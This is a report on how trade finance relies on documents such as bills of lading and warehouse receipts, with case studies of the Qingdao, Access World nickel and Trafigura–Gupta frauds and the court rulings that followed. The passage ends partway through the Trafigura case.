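# Synthetic documents and documentary trust in international commodity trade

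## How documents stand in for cargo in trade finance

Trade finance is lending that pays for goods on their way from a seller to a buyer. In commodities such as metals, oil and grain, one cargo can be worth tens of millions of dollars, and the bank or trader that finances it rarely sees it. The lender relies instead on documents such as a carrier's statement that copper is aboard a ship, a warehouse's statement that copper is in storage, or a seller's invoice. Documentary trust, the willingness to pay based on such documents, makes the trade quick to fund but also exposes it to fraud. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2024) lists three large cases, proven or alleged, at warehouses alone, involving Qingdao in 2014, nickel in 2016 and Guangdong aluminium in 2022. Generative AI now offers a new way to produce synthetic documents, which are documents that someone has created or altered with it.

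A single transaction typically involves 20 entities and 10 to 20 paper documents totalling more than 100 pages, according to *Electronic trade documents* (2021), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales. Commodity traders often choose English law for their contracts wherever the goods are, so English rules on these documents matter well beyond England.

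### A cargo of copper

In a hypothetical trade, a producer in Chile sells 10,000 tonnes of refined copper, worth US$90 million at US$9,000 a tonne, to a trading company in Singapore. The trader ships it to Busan in South Korea, stores it there for three months and then sells it to a cable maker. The documents are the ones normally used in such a trade.

| Stage | Document | Who issues it | Who relies on it | Who has seen the metal |
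|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading in Chile | Bill of lading | The carrier | The trader and its bank | The producer, the ship's crew, perhaps a surveyor |
| Payment | Letter of credit | The trader's bank | The producer | Nobody at the bank |
| Unloading in Busan | Letter of indemnity | The trader | The carrier | The crew and the port's staff |
| Storage | Warehouse receipt | The warehouse | The trader and a second bank | The warehouse's staff |
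| Resale | Invoice | The trader | A lender that buys the debt | The cable maker, once the copper arrives |

When the copper goes aboard, the carrier signs a bill of lading and gives it to the producer. The bill has three functions. It is a receipt that records what the carrier took charge of, on which ship and when. It is evidence of the contract of carriage, which a later holder can enforce against the carrier. It is also a document of title, so transferring the bill transfers the right to possession of the copper.

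The Law Commission explains that a paper recording a right is ordinarily just evidence of it, so handing over the paper does not transfer the right. Bills of lading belong to an exceptional class of documents, rooted in the customs of medieval merchants, for which handing over the paper does transfer the right. The holder has "constructive possession", meaning that the law treats the holder as possessing the copper while it is on someone else's ship. The producer can therefore sell the cargo while it is crossing the Pacific by signing the back of the bill (an indorsement) and passing it on, without asking the carrier. A bank can take the bill as a pledge in much the same way.

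A "straight" bill of lading, which names only one recipient, cannot be transferred in this way. Traders call the ordinary kind "negotiable", but its new holder generally gets no better title to the goods than the previous holder had.

Carriers also tend to issue bills of lading in sets of three originals, and a carrier fulfills its duty by delivering against any one of them. Judges complained about this practice in the nineteenth century because it can let three people claim the same cargo. Buyers and banks protect themselves by demanding the full set, which the Law Commission suggests may be why so few reported cases involve this kind of fraud.

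### Payment against documents

The producer does not want to ship US$90 million of copper on the trader's promise alone, and the trader does not want to pay before the copper has sailed. A letter of credit solves this problem. The trader asks its bank in Singapore to promise payment to the producer if the producer presents certain documents, typically the invoice, the full set of bills of lading, an insurance document, and certificates of weight and quality. The producer hands these to a bank in Chile, which checks them, pays the producer and forwards them to the Singapore bank. The Singapore bank reimburses the bank in Chile, and the trader then owes the Singapore bank.

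Letters of credit usually adopt the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. Under article 5, banks "deal with documents and not with goods". Article 14 requires them to decide from the documents alone whether they appear on their face to comply, and gives them at most five banking days to do so. If the documents comply, the bank that issued the credit must pay. Article 34 frees banks from responsibility for whether any document is genuine or falsified, and for the quantity, value or existence of the goods.

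These rules have a commercial purpose. The producer ships on the strength of a bank's promise to pay, and that promise would be worth much less if the bank could reopen the quality of the copper whenever the trader complained. If the bank pays in good faith against a convincing forgery, the trader still has to reimburse it. (Courts allow a narrow exception for fraud.) That protection fails when the trader is insolvent or committed the fraud itself. The bank then has to recover its money from the copper, and article 34 does not ensure that any was shipped.

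The bank examines the documents for consistency, which means that data in one must not conflict with data in another, though they need not be identical. It treats a document as an original if it bears what looks like the issuer's original signature, stamp or label. Under the ICC's guidance on banking practice, a mixture of type styles and font sizes in one document does not by itself mean that the document has been corrected. But in *Invisible cargo, visible risk*, an interview about his work at the International Maritime Bureau, which investigates trade fraud, Cuckney (2025) describes inconsistent fonts and ink colours as common signs of deception. A bank may therefore have no grounds to refuse payment over a feature that an investigator would find suspicious.

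### When the ship arrives before the papers

The bills travel from the producer to the bank in Chile, then to Singapore, then to the trader. The ship may well reach Busan before they do. The Swedish Club's *Standard form Letter of Indemnity* (2023), a notice from an insurer of shipowners' liabilities, gives the basic rule that the carrier delivers to the first party that presents an original bill at the destination. If no bill has reached Busan, the ship waits, and each day of waiting costs somebody money.

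The usual solution is a letter of indemnity, in which the trader promises to cover the carrier's losses if it releases the copper without the bill and someone with a better claim appears later. The Swedish Club advises its members to resist such requests, but many do not or cannot. In *Updated Suite Of IG-Approved Letter Of Indemnity Wordings*, a circular from another of these insurers, Walton (2023) reports that delivery on an indemnity is "almost the rule" in some trades. A shipowner that accepts one prejudices its insurance cover. The insurer will then pay only if its board chooses to, so the shipowner is left relying on the trader's credit.

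This makes the bills less valuable to the bank, which may hold all three originals when the copper is already in a shed in Busan, or sold. The bank cannot tell from the bills that the cargo has gone. It can sue the carrier for delivering without the bill, but a legal claim is weaker security than US$90 million of copper.

### Copper in a warehouse

In Busan the copper goes into a warehouse, and the warehouse keeper issues a receipt. The Model Law on Warehouse Receipts from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) defines the receipt by the warehouse's acknowledgement that it holds the goods for the holder and its promise to deliver them to the holder. The receipt resembles a bill of lading for goods on land, but whether it works like one depends on the legal system.

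In English law, handing over a warehouse receipt does not transfer possession of the goods, because the receipt is not a document of title at common law. The transfer also requires attornment, in which the warehouse acknowledges to the new party that it now holds the goods for them. Until then, according to *Warehouse receipts, fraud and attornment* (2019), the law firm HFW's summary of one such dispute, there is no relationship between the warehouse and the person who took the receipt by indorsement.

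*Mercuria v Citibank*, decided in London in 2015, was largely about whether handing over warehouse receipts counts as delivering the metal they cover. The trading house Mercuria had sold metal to Citibank under an agreement to buy it back. HFW's *Qingdao* (2015) gives the amount in dispute as US$270 million. After evidence of fraud emerged at the Chinese ports where the metal was stored, Citibank tried to return it by giving Mercuria the receipts. The judge held that this was not delivery, because no warehouse had attorned to Mercuria, meaning acknowledged that it held the metal on Mercuria's behalf.

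Under New York's commercial code, by contrast, a person who properly takes a negotiable document of title acquires title to both the document and the goods, along with the issuer's direct obligation to deliver. The rule appears in the section *Rights Acquired by Due Negotiation*, in the part of the code titled *Warehouse Receipts and Bills of Lading*, which covers both kinds of document.

English law treats bills of lading and warehouse receipts differently mostly for historical reasons. English merchants used bills of lading to sell goods at sea, and the courts recognised their custom. Neither the courts nor Parliament has given warehouse receipts the same recognition. Some lawyers think warehouse receipts already have this status because an 1889 statute defines "document of title" widely enough to include them. In *Constructive Delivery*, a case comment from the University of Oxford Faculty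 of Law, Wei Jian Chan argues that the wide definition serves a different purpose, which is to protect certain buyers who purchase from someone without good title. Chan also argues on policy grounds that if several kinds of document could each give possession of one stock of metal, several people could each believe that they possessed it.

That danger is real, and insisting on attornment guards against it only if the warehouse is honest and keeps good records. Contracts can also create exceptions. The London Metal Exchange's rules, which bind its members and approved warehouses, made the exchange's paper warrants work as documents of title before it replaced them with electronic ones. UNCITRAL's Model Law, adopted in 2024, would give the good-faith holder of a negotiable receipt strong rights of its own, but only in countries that enact it.

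A careful lender in Busan would ask for attornment whatever the local rule, because it puts the lender in direct contact with the one party that ought to know whether the copper is there and to whom it has been promised. Attornment can also give the lender someone to sue. In a 2020 case between the lender Scipion and a company called Vallis, the pledge was unavailable. HFW explains that Scipion's claim succeeded because Vallis had attorned to it, agreeing to hold the goods on its behalf.

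### Raising money on the stored metal and on the invoice

The trader has US$90 million tied up in the goods in the warehouse and wants most of it back. It could take an ordinary loan against the warehouse receipt. In the sequence that UNCITRAL sets out, the bank holds the receipt until a buyer for the goods pays the bank directly. The bank then gives the receipt to the buyer, who exchanges it for the goods at the warehouse. The bank deducts the debt from the payment and sends the trader the rest.

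Metal traders often prefer a repurchase deal, or "repo". The trader sells the copper, worth US$90 million, to a second bank for, say, US$81 million and agrees to buy it back in three months for US$82.2 million. The extra US$1.2 million is interest, at roughly 6% a year. The copper stays where it is, but the bank owns it outright for those three months. If the trader goes bankrupt, ownership protects the bank better than a pledge would, provided the copper exists and was the trader's to sell. The US$9 million gap between the price and the copper's value protects the bank if copper prices fall, but not if the copper is missing from the warehouse.

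Later the trader unwinds the repo and sells the copper to the cable maker, which has 90 days to pay. The trader can sell the unpaid invoice or borrow against it, which is called receivables finance. The lender's security is now a debt instead of metal, and the evidence for it is weaker, because the invoice comes from the borrower and not from a carrier or warehouse that had custody of the goods. Even under a letter of credit, the invoice doesn't have to be signed. The lender can ask the cable maker whether it owes the money, which is probably more useful than examining the invoice. Cuckney thinks non-bank lenders in supply chain finance run a somewhat higher risk of fraud, because their clients are often several steps away from the physical cargo.

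### Why lenders accept paper

Lenders sometimes insist on seeing the cargo. *Fighting trade-related fraud* (Dann, 2023), an article in Deutsche Bank's own magazine, describes the bank tracking ships and sending its staff or outside surveyors into warehouses. But Christian Ressel, who works on trade finance risk at the bank, tells Dann that "you cannot check every vessel or warehouse for every transaction".

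The most obvious reason to rely on documents is distance. The Singapore bank's money is at stake while the copper is at sea, where nobody can usefully inspect it. Inspections would also add cost. A bank may finance a great many cargoes at thin margins, and even checking documents, which staff have largely done by hand, already raises the price of credit. Speed matters too, because US$90 million costs US$15,000 a day in interest at 6% a year, and a cargo may change hands several times on one voyage. If every buyer sent an inspector, the ship would dock before the inspections were finished. Documents let each buyer rely on the carrier's single look at the cargo, which works as long as the carrier did look and did issue the documents.

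### House bills and the missing list

The company that signs a bill of lading often has no ship. Suppose the producer had packed the copper into about 400 containers of 25 tonnes each and given them to a non-vessel-operating common carrier (NVOCC), a freight company that issues its own bills of lading and buys space on other companies' ships. The NVOCC would give the producer a "house bill", and the shipping line would give the NVOCC a separate "master bill" for the same containers. The bank that pays for the copper would receive the house bill, so its claim for delivery would be against the NVOCC, a firm it may know nothing about.

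Under article 14 of UCP 600, a party other than the carrier, shipowner, master or charterer may issue a transport document if it meets the usual requirements on its face, including naming a carrier and bearing a signature on that carrier's behalf. Article 26 also permits the words "said by shipper to contain". Because the producer packs and seals the containers, such a bill confirms only the receipt of 400 closed boxes. The producer, which is seeking payment, is the only party that has seen whether they hold copper.

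*How fake documents can exploit gaps in trade finance*, published in August 2025 by the TT Club, which insures transport companies, describes two attempts to exploit house bills. One involved cosmetics bound for Nigeria, the other scrap metal from Southampton bound for Vietnam and Egypt. In each, two house bills carried the same container number. The cosmetics container and the scrap metal did not exist. One set of documents also included an insurance certificate from a company dissolved three years earlier. Investigators and banks caught both attempts before anyone lost money, though the fraud was fairly easy to detect. The clearest warning was the repeated container number, which the forgers could have avoided by using a different number on each bill.

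There is no standard bill of lading to compare a suspect one with. English statute does not define the term, and courts decide whether a document is a bill of lading from its title, contents and customary wording. UCP 600 accepts a bill "however named". Carriers and freight companies each use their own templates, which, as Cuckney points out, makes it hard to say definitely that something is wrong with a document. Some large trading groups own shipping businesses, so the group that wants the loan can also produce the bill.

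There is also no central list of the bills in circulation. An ordinary bill is useful because its holder can transfer it without telling the carrier, a registrar or anyone else, but this means the transfer leaves no record outside the paper. Dann reports that customer confidentiality has kept banks from sharing information about what they have financed, and that borrowers have taken the same documents from bank to bank.

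### Four questions about any document

A lender needs to check four things about any of these documents: origin, integrity, truth and uniqueness. Origin is whether the named issuer really issued the document, for instance whether the carrier named on the bill signed it. Integrity is whether anyone has changed it since, such as by turning 1,000 tonnes into 10,000. Truth is whether its contents are accurate, so that the cargo really is 10,000 tonnes of copper. Uniqueness is whether it is the only claim on the goods or the debt. These four are independent, so a bill can come from the right carrier, unaltered, and still describe copper that was never loaded.

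The word "synthetic" describes only how a document was made. If a warehouse uses a language model to draft an accurate receipt, the receipt is synthetic, but there is nothing wrong with it.

Three kinds of bad document follow from the four questions, and the copper in Busan can illustrate each.

- A *forged document* does not come from its stated issuer, or someone altered it after issue without authority. A fraudster copies the Busan warehouse's letterhead and signature onto a receipt for 10,000 tonnes, and the warehouse has never heard of it.
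- A *false document* comes from its stated issuer but is untrue. The warehouse manager signs a real receipt for 10,000 tonnes when the shed holds 6,000.
- A *duplicate document* belongs to a second set that gives another party a claim on the same goods. The warehouse issues a receipt for the copper to one bank on Monday and another, for the same bundles, to a different bank on Thursday.

Commercial codes make some of the same distinctions. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Documents of Title*, for example, has separate sections for altered bills and for duplicates. The categories can overlap, because a dishonest warehouse may issue two receipts that are both false, but the distinctions are useful because different checks catch each kind. Independent confirmation, which means asking the stated issuer through a channel the borrower does not control, will expose a forged receipt in one phone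 call. It will not expose a false receipt if the manager who signed it answers, so the lender also needs someone to count and weigh the metal. Weighing will not reveal a duplicate, because all 10,000 tonnes are in the shed. To detect double financing, where the trader borrows from two banks against the same metal, a bank has to learn what the other bank holds.

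## Forged warehouse receipts and goods pledged several times

In 2014, the same goods at the Chinese port of Qingdao were pledged to several lenders, who learned of each other's claims only after the authorities had shut the warehouses. Two years later, a group of traders raised about US$300 million on nickel with forged receipts, which were copied from real ones but not issued by the warehouse they named. Both frauds predate generative AI, and neither required high-quality forgeries.

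### Qingdao, 2014

Decheng Resources, a private metals trader, used fake warehouse receipts to borrow several times against single cargoes of copper and aluminium, as Bermingham (2017) recounts in *Qingdao's legacy*. Suppose a stack of copper is worth US$7 million and three banks each lend US$6 million against it. Each bank thinks its collateral is worth US$1 million more than its loan, but together they have lent US$18 million. No bank has a reason to collect the copper while the borrower repays each loan on time, perhaps with money from the next one, but if several banks try to collect it, they will find there isn't enough to cover their loans.

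Chinese companies also had an unusual reason to borrow on metal. Renminbi deposits paid more interest than a letter of credit cost, so a company could profit by borrowing under the credit and depositing the money. To use the credit, it had to trade a commodity, so it needed the paperwork of a metal trade more than the metal itself. Calver (2022), the High Court judge in the later nickel case, quotes an explanation of this practice that Straits, a Singapore metals firm, gave its auditors in 2014. He found the explanation misleading about Straits' own deals, but an expert witness described the same practice.

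The suspicions surfaced in late May 2014. In June the port blocked some shipments while investigators looked for missing metal and metal pledged two or three times, according to *Warehousing*, Metal Bulletin's timeline of both frauds. Bermingham names Citi, Standard Bank, Standard Chartered and HSBC among the exposed banks, and Mercuria, Glencore and Trafigura among the traders. Companies then sued the port, the warehouse operators and one another. The state-owned Citic Resources went to court to recover alumina and copper from a warehouse operator, and a coal company's subsidiary claimed US$89.75 million from a Citic unit for aluminium it had never received.

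Estimates of the damage range from about US$1 billion to several billion, partly because they measure different things. Bermingham puts international losses at more than US$1 billion and the exposure of Chinese banks at more than US$3 billion. Exposure is the amount a bank could lose, and the bank may recover some of it from the borrower or other security. Adding up the banks' figures also counts the same metal several times, as with the three loans on one stack of copper. For years nobody could check, because the warehouses stayed locked. Trafigura's storage subsidiary had issued certificates for metal at Qingdao and the nearby port of Penglai, but Trafigura wrote in its 2016 annual report that it still could not verify how much metal was there or who owned it.

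The port's operator said in September 2014 that the fraud involved about 400,000 tonnes of material: 300,000 of alumina (the powder from which smelters make aluminium), 80,000 of aluminium and 20,000 of copper. At rough 2014 prices, the material would have been worth about US$400 million, a tenth of the two estimates combined. The comparison is loose, because some loans may have been secured on metal elsewhere or on no metal at all, but it suggests that the claims far exceeded the value of the goods.

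The London litigation between Citi and Mercuria left open who should bear the loss. Mercuria had bought the metal from Dezheng Resources, a company related to Decheng, before selling it to Citi. Citi could not claim the price because handing over receipts did not count as delivery. But Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Loses $270 Million Claim Over Mercuria Repo Metal Deal in China* (2015) also reports that the judge let Citi terminate the agreement and excused it from delivering the metal, while ordering it to pay damages. *Citi vs Mercuria*, in the trade finance magazine GTR, reports that both sides claimed victory. The companies settled on undisclosed terms in December 2016. The ruling did reassure banks that repurchase deals were valid.

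Decheng's chief executive went to prison, but the problem recurred. The 2022 Guangdong aluminium case, which is on Stephenson Harwood's list of warehouse frauds, also involved allegations that borrowers had pledged the same metal more than once.

### Nickel in Access World's warehouses, 2016 to 2017

After the Qingdao fraud, owners moved metal to places such as Busan and Malaysia. Access World, a Glencore subsidiary formerly called Pacorini, stored some of the nickel involved in the next large fraud at its warehouses in Busan and Malaysia. Both the nickel and the original receipts were real.

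| Party | Part in the trades | What it held |
|---|---|---|
| Access World | Stored the nickel and issued the receipts | The nickel |
| Straits | Owned the nickel and sold scans of its receipts | The original receipts, until it pledged them to its own lenders |
| Come Harvest and Mega Wealth | Sold the nickel to brokers without owning it | Colour scans, and forgeries made from them |
| ED&F Man Capital Markets | Broker that bought from both companies and resold to ANZ | Nine forged receipts, as collateral |
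| ANZ | Australian bank whose trading arm paid for the nickel | 83 forged receipts |
| Marex | Broker that bought from Come Harvest and resold to Natixis | Other forged receipts |
| Natixis | French bank that paid for the nickel | 16 forged receipts |

Steven Kao, an adviser to Come Harvest and Mega Wealth, handled the dealings with Straits. His associate Wai Kwok Wong controlled both companies and had served eight years in a Chinese prison for a fraud involving letters of credit for aluminium. From January 2014 Straits sent Kao's companies colour scans of its receipts, which it had already endorsed on the back, and kept the originals. In November 2014 Kao offered to pay, in return for scans, 0.3% of the nickel's value for the first six days and 0.05% for each day after that. The daily charge comes to about 18% a year. For the first such deal Straits drew up an invoice for US$69,811.88 and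 a contract, which Calver found to be a sham, describing the money as payment for market information by telephone and email.

Calver also found that Kao and Wong used the scans to forge the receipts. The forger gave each one the number of a real receipt for real nickel and copied the signatures. The chain of endorsements appeared to run from Straits to Come Harvest or Mega Wealth, then to ED&F Man, then to ANZ. At each step the seller signed the back of the receipt and passed it on, as in a genuine sale.

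A second document made the forgeries more convincing. Straits asked Access World for letters, eventually addressed to ANZ, confirming that the warehouse would release the nickel to whoever brought in the properly endorsed original receipt. The letters were genuine and their contents were true, but they did not confirm that ANZ had an original.

Between May and October 2016, ED&F Man signed 28 contracts to buy nickel, each meant as the first half of a repurchase deal. The two sellers had the option, but no obligation, to buy the nickel back. In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *E D & F Man Capital Markets Ltd v Steven Kai Shing Kao*, Males (2022) explains that once ANZ had the receipts, it paid ED&F Man, which then paid the sellers. ED&F Man paid about US$284 million in all. It sold 83 of its 92 receipts to ANZ for about US$291 million, and press reports at the time put ANZ's loss at more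 than US$300 million. Natixis lost about US$32 million through Marex.

The forger did not need much skill. A forensic expert described the signatures as "fairly poor tracings or simulations". ED&F Man's staff compared signatures, tonnages and brands with their records but did not examine the watermarks, paper or authenticity stickers, because they assumed that ANZ was doing so. ANZ sometimes paid within an hour of receiving the documents, so Calver concluded that any checks it made were minimal. The warning in Come Harvest's accounts was easier to spot. The company had net assets of HK$1.78 million (roughly US$230,000), yet ED&F Man paid it as much as US$170 million in five months. The broker's main contact for the deals had only "glanced through" the accounts.

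In the nickel fraud, there was enough metal to cover every genuine receipt, whereas at Qingdao there was too little for everyone who had a claim to it. Straits sold all the nickel in early 2017. ANZ and Natixis had paid for copies of receipts, which gave them no right to any of it.

The nickel still supported two sets of financing. Straits had borrowed from its own lenders against the originals while Kao's companies raised money on the forgeries. In June 2016 a Straits employee passed on the "biggest concern" of managers at Straits' parent company, CWT, that Kao was using the copies to "double finance". Some financial groups were exposed to both sets of receipts. ANZ financed Straits against originals and also bought forgeries from ED&F Man. VAM, a hedge fund mostly owned by the Carlyle Group, lent to Straits against originals, and companies in the same group bought forgeries from Kao's side.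 Comparing receipt numbers between lenders, or perhaps just within one of them, might have exposed the scheme long before 2017.

### How the forgeries came to light

In November 2016 Marex began asking whether Straits still had any interest in nickel that Marex believed it had bought. Straits replied that its interest would end when its buyer paid in full, which implied a sale that had never taken place. On 12 January 2017 Marex took its receipts to Access World for authentication, and they failed. A colleague at Straits reported that the serial numbers were wrong. Another replied that the QR code on a scan had worked when she once tried it, so the code evidently still worked after being copied.

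The news reached ED&F Man the same day. Access World rejected ED&F Man's nine receipts by 16 January and one of ANZ's on 23 January. Metal Bulletin reports that only one of ANZ's 84 Access World receipts was genuine. Meanwhile, Straits hurried to sell the nickel before Marex could have it frozen. *Same paper in, same paper out* (2023), by the law firm WFW, links the two English cases and a later ANZ lawsuit in Hong Kong to the same fraudsters, who took more than US$326 million over some 18 months.

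### Who bore the loss

In *Natixis v Marex*, decided in London in 2019, Natixis sued Marex for failing to deliver genuine receipts, and Marex sued Access World for having told it by email that some of the forged receipts were authentic. The insurer UK P&I Club's *QCR Spring 2020* (2020) summarises the result.

Natixis won in full against Marex. The contracts required Marex to deliver warehouse receipts, and the judge, Simon Bryan, interpreted this to mean "objectively genuine" receipts, so Marex was liable even though somebody else had forged the ones it delivered. Marex argued that both parties had made the same mistake, which can make a contract void, but Bryan held that Marex had accepted the risk of forgery by promising receipts. He also found that Marex had no positive belief that the receipts were genuine, and that it could still have obtained real ones for the same nickel after the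 forgeries came to light. According to HFW, Natixis also recovered its hedging losses.

Marex did less well against Access World. Its contract claim failed because Access World had never promised it anything; Marex had received the receipts by endorsement, not from Access World. Its negligence claim partly succeeded because Access World owed Marex a duty of care when it checked the receipts and had breached that duty. According to the barristers at Quadrant Chambers, however, Access World owed no such duty to Natixis, and its careless authentication concerned only the last two of the five contracts.

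Onstad (2019) reports in *Judge orders Marex to pay most of $32 million metals fraud bill* that Access World's standard terms also capped its liability at €100,000 per receipt. Even if the cap had applied to all 16 receipts, the total would have been €1.6 million, about a twentieth of the loss. Onstad also reports that Bryan thought Access World deserved "the lion's share" of the blame but cut Marex's recovery by a quarter because Marex had been careless too. Marex's insurers refused to pay, arguing that Marex had not told them what it should have, and then settled confidentially.

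A bank in Natixis's position is therefore safe as long as the broker that sold it the receipts can pay. If the broker cannot, the warehouse's confirmation is worth little, because the warehouse's liability is capped and it gave the confirmation to somebody else. A lender that wants to rely on a confirmation should ask for it in its own name and find out how much the warehouse would owe if the confirmation were wrong.

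ED&F Man, which had already settled with ANZ, had no confirmation on which to base a claim, so it sued the people behind the fraud. Calver held Come Harvest, Mega Wealth, Kao and Kao's company Genesis liable for deceit, and held that Straits had joined a conspiracy to injure ED&F Man by unlawful means. Straits argued that it could not be liable unless it knew about the forgeries. Calver accepted that Straits might not have known how Kao was deceiving the financiers, but held it liable because it knew, certainly by February 2016, that he was using the scans to do so. A company that supplies copies of its receipts can therefore be liable for a forgery it did not know about, if it knows that someone is using the copies to deceive lenders.

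The damages were US$284.5 million, less US$1.8 million from defendants who had settled, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Summary* (2022). Straits objected that ED&F Man had resold most of the receipts at a profit and then settled with ANZ for less than ANZ had paid. Calver treated the resale and the settlement as separate business that did not reduce the loss, and Straits failed to get the damages cut on appeal, as GTR's *Warehouse receipt fraud* reports. When Calver gave judgment, five years after the fraud came to light, ED&F Man had recovered only the US$1.8 million, according to GTR's *Forged documents and misled banks*.

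### Would a telephone call have been enough?

The forged nickel receipts were harder to detect by telephone than wholly invented ones because each copied a real receipt. Whether a call exposed the forgery would have depended on what the lender asked.

Asking the warehouse keeper whether the nickel was there would not have revealed the problem, because the keeper would truthfully have said yes. The people arranging the deal expected such a call. In January 2014 Sherraine He, Straits' head of trade services, emailed Kao the steps of the deal, one of which was that his bank would "call the warehouse keeper" to confirm the cargo.

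Asking Access World who owned the nickel would have helped little more. It would have named Straits, as a lender holding a properly endorsed original would have expected. Warehouses are not told when a receipt is endorsed, so their records show the first owner until someone returns the original. When ANZ asked to see its nickel in the summer of 2016, Access World said the system would show Straits as the owner, and ANZ did not find this suspicious.

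Access World passed several enquiries on to Straits, and Straits' staff misled it each time. When ING claimed to be releasing nickel in January 2015, He told the warehouse that Straits had already endorsed and released the receipt, though Straits had supplied only a scan. Straits gave a similar answer in May 2015 about five receipts that Natixis thought it held. That July a surveyor for VAM asked to check nickel under 11 receipts, and He described VAM as a potential buyer that only wanted to see the cargo. These lenders had gone to a warehouse that the borrower did not control, but the warehouse relied on Straits, which earned more than two-thirds of its income from Kao's business.

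ANZ's inspection in August 2016, which Straits permitted, did not help either. Beforehand, one of Kao's employees had told Straits that the inspection would be fine as long as ANZ did not learn that Straits had pledged the goods to its own bank. Asking Access World directly about a pledge might also have failed, because it might not have known of one. When Straits borrowed from VAM in 2015, He had pressed the fund not to tell the warehouse that the fund held the originals.

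Returning the receipts to the warehouse for cancellation would have exposed the forgeries, if the warehouse had examined them properly. Before paying, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which ED&F Man also approached in June 2016, usually surrendered a receipt to the warehouse and had a new one issued in its own name. Kao's side refused to allow this and insisted on "same paper in, same paper out", meaning that the buyer had to return the same receipt it had been given. Commonwealth Bank asked why, got no satisfactory answer and did not finance the deals. In May, ANZ had asked why the client wanted to use endorsed receipts when a confirmation sent directly by the warehouse would be quicker. ANZ accepted the client's refusal and carried on.

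Reissue would probably have stopped the nickel fraud at the first receipt. In a reissue, the warehouse examines the paper and attorns, meaning it acknowledges that it now holds the goods for the new owner. The examination is the weak point, as Marex's case shows. Marex told Bermingham, for *Fraud rocks Asian trade finance, again*, that Access World had authenticated its receipts and that a specialist firm had inspected the metal before the deals went ahead. The nickel was there for the inspectors to find. If an examiner had also missed the forgery, the warehouse might have cancelled the copy and issued a genuine receipt for nickel that belonged to Straits.

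At Qingdao, a call to the warehouse might have exposed a forged receipt. But it would not have revealed a second loan if the warehouse had issued two receipts for the same copper and its staff were willing to confirm both. Reissuing the receipt would have protected a bank only if the warehouse kept a single, accurate record of who had a claim to each stack.

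## Genuine-looking bills of lading for the wrong cargo

The Access World fraud used forged receipts for real nickel. In the next large nickel fraud, most of the bills of lading seem to have come from the shipping lines named on them, but the containers held stainless steel, aluminium or iron. The victim was Trafigura, the trading house that also had metal locked up at Qingdao. In *Trafigura v Gupta* (Saini, 2026), the High Court found on 30 January 2026 that the metals trader Prateek Gupta had devised the fraud and carried it out through seven companies, which the people involved loosely called "UIL".

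Trafigura and UIL traded 542 cargoes of supposed nickel, worth about US$3.3 billion. Trafigura sued over 107 of them, for which it had paid around US$500 million. It still held 91 of those cargoes at the end of 2022, and none turned out to be nickel. Seventy-seven were stainless steel, which fetched about US$7.9 million at auction, and three were aluminium ingots, which raised about US$1.7 million. The other 11 were iron briquettes that Trafigura could not sell. It recovered US$9.75 million, or about 2% of what it had paid. It is unclear how many of the cargoes outside the lawsuit were nickel, because UIL bought most of them back unopened.

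### Lending on nickel at sea

From 2018, the two sides used an arrangement called transit financing. It was documented as a pair of sales but worked as a loan against metal on a ship, much like a repurchase deal on metal in a warehouse.

1. A UIL company sold Trafigura a cargo of nickel in sealed containers. Trafigura paid about 90% of the provisional price when it received the bills of lading, and held back the rest as protection against a fall in the nickel price.
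2. Trafigura sold the cargo on to Citi and promised to buy it back. Citi took title and received the original bills. Its loans lasted about a month, and it usually renewed them until the voyage was over.
3. The containers travelled between ports, typically for three to six months.
4. As the ship neared its destination, another UIL company offered to buy the cargo. Trafigura bought it back from Citi and handed over the bills in return for payment.
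5. Trafigura paid the first UIL company the balance of the price, less interest for each day it had financed the cargo.

UIL had no obligation to buy anything back, but Trafigura's head of nickel trading, Sokratis Oikonomou, told the court that this had not worried him. He said the contracts were for nickel at least 99.8% pure, of a brand that the London Metal Exchange accepts, so Trafigura could easily have sold it to somebody else.

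The profit on each cargo was small. Saini's sample cargo had a stated value of US$11.4 million, and Trafigura's initial payment was US$10.8 million. In September 2020 Thibault Barthelme, who ran trade finance for refined metals at Trafigura, wrote that UIL was paying 5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, while Trafigura could finance the same cargo at 0.75 points above it. At those rates Trafigura would keep about US$150,000 on a four-month voyage. If the containers held steel and UIL did not buy them back, Trafigura would lose nearly all of the US$10.8 million.

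### Why nobody opened the containers

Buyers normally discover what a cargo contains when they need to use it. In this scheme, the final buyer was usually another UIL company, which had no reason to complain about paying nickel prices for steel. Trafigura and Citi held the bills only while the containers were in transit. Saini pointed out that the scheme would have worked just as well with empty containers, and Gupta's barrister accepted this.

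Checking the bills with the shipping line would not have revealed that the cargo was wrong. The Mediterranean Shipping Company issued the bill for the sample cargo, but a UIL company supplied the description of the goods as 17 bundles of nickel cathodes, including their weight and brand. The line could have truthfully confirmed that it had issued the bill and was carrying the container. In the report's terms, the bill passed the tests of origin and integrity but failed the test of truth. Such bills were good for delivery, and Trafigura eventually used them to take possession of the 91 cargoes, but the goods delivered were not nickel.

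The insurance certificate and the invoice for the sample cargo repeated the false description of the metal as nickel cathodes. Trafigura's contracts also required a certificate of analysis, in which the producer states the metal's purity. Trafigura often paid without one, but when it asked, UIL could supply a certificate showing pure nickel for a container of stainless steel. Four matching documents provide little more assurance than one if the seller is the source of all four descriptions. Even a genuine certificate would not have shown that the nickel it described was in that container unless somebody opened the container and compared the bundles with it.

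Trafigura also had some reason to trust UIL. The companies had traded since about 2014 without complaints from Trafigura's customers. Gupta's own records listed 27 transit-financed cargoes between October 2018 and September 2019, worth about US$100 million, which he said were all real nickel. Saini concluded that this period was a test run in which Gupta learned that Trafigura would not inspect a cargo as long as UIL bought it back.

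UIL still needed money to buy back the worthless cargoes at nickel prices, with interest. Gupta never explained how UIL could have done this without selling more of them. Saini compared Trafigura's position to that of an investor in a Ponzi scheme, where money from new investors pays the old ones. According to a report Gupta sent to Oikonomou in October 2022, annual volumes had grown from 17,417 tonnes in 2018 to 69,165 tonnes in 2021.

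### How the fraud came to light

Nickel prices jumped in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, raising the nominal value of the cargoes Citi was financing. The London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading. On 6 March Barthelme put Trafigura's exposure to UIL at about US$800 million and warned that it would be "catastrophic" if Citi asked Trafigura to buy everything back. Trafigura's traders wanted to move some of the metal into warehouses, where staff would have unloaded and examined it. Gupta objected that he had already promised the cargoes to customers.

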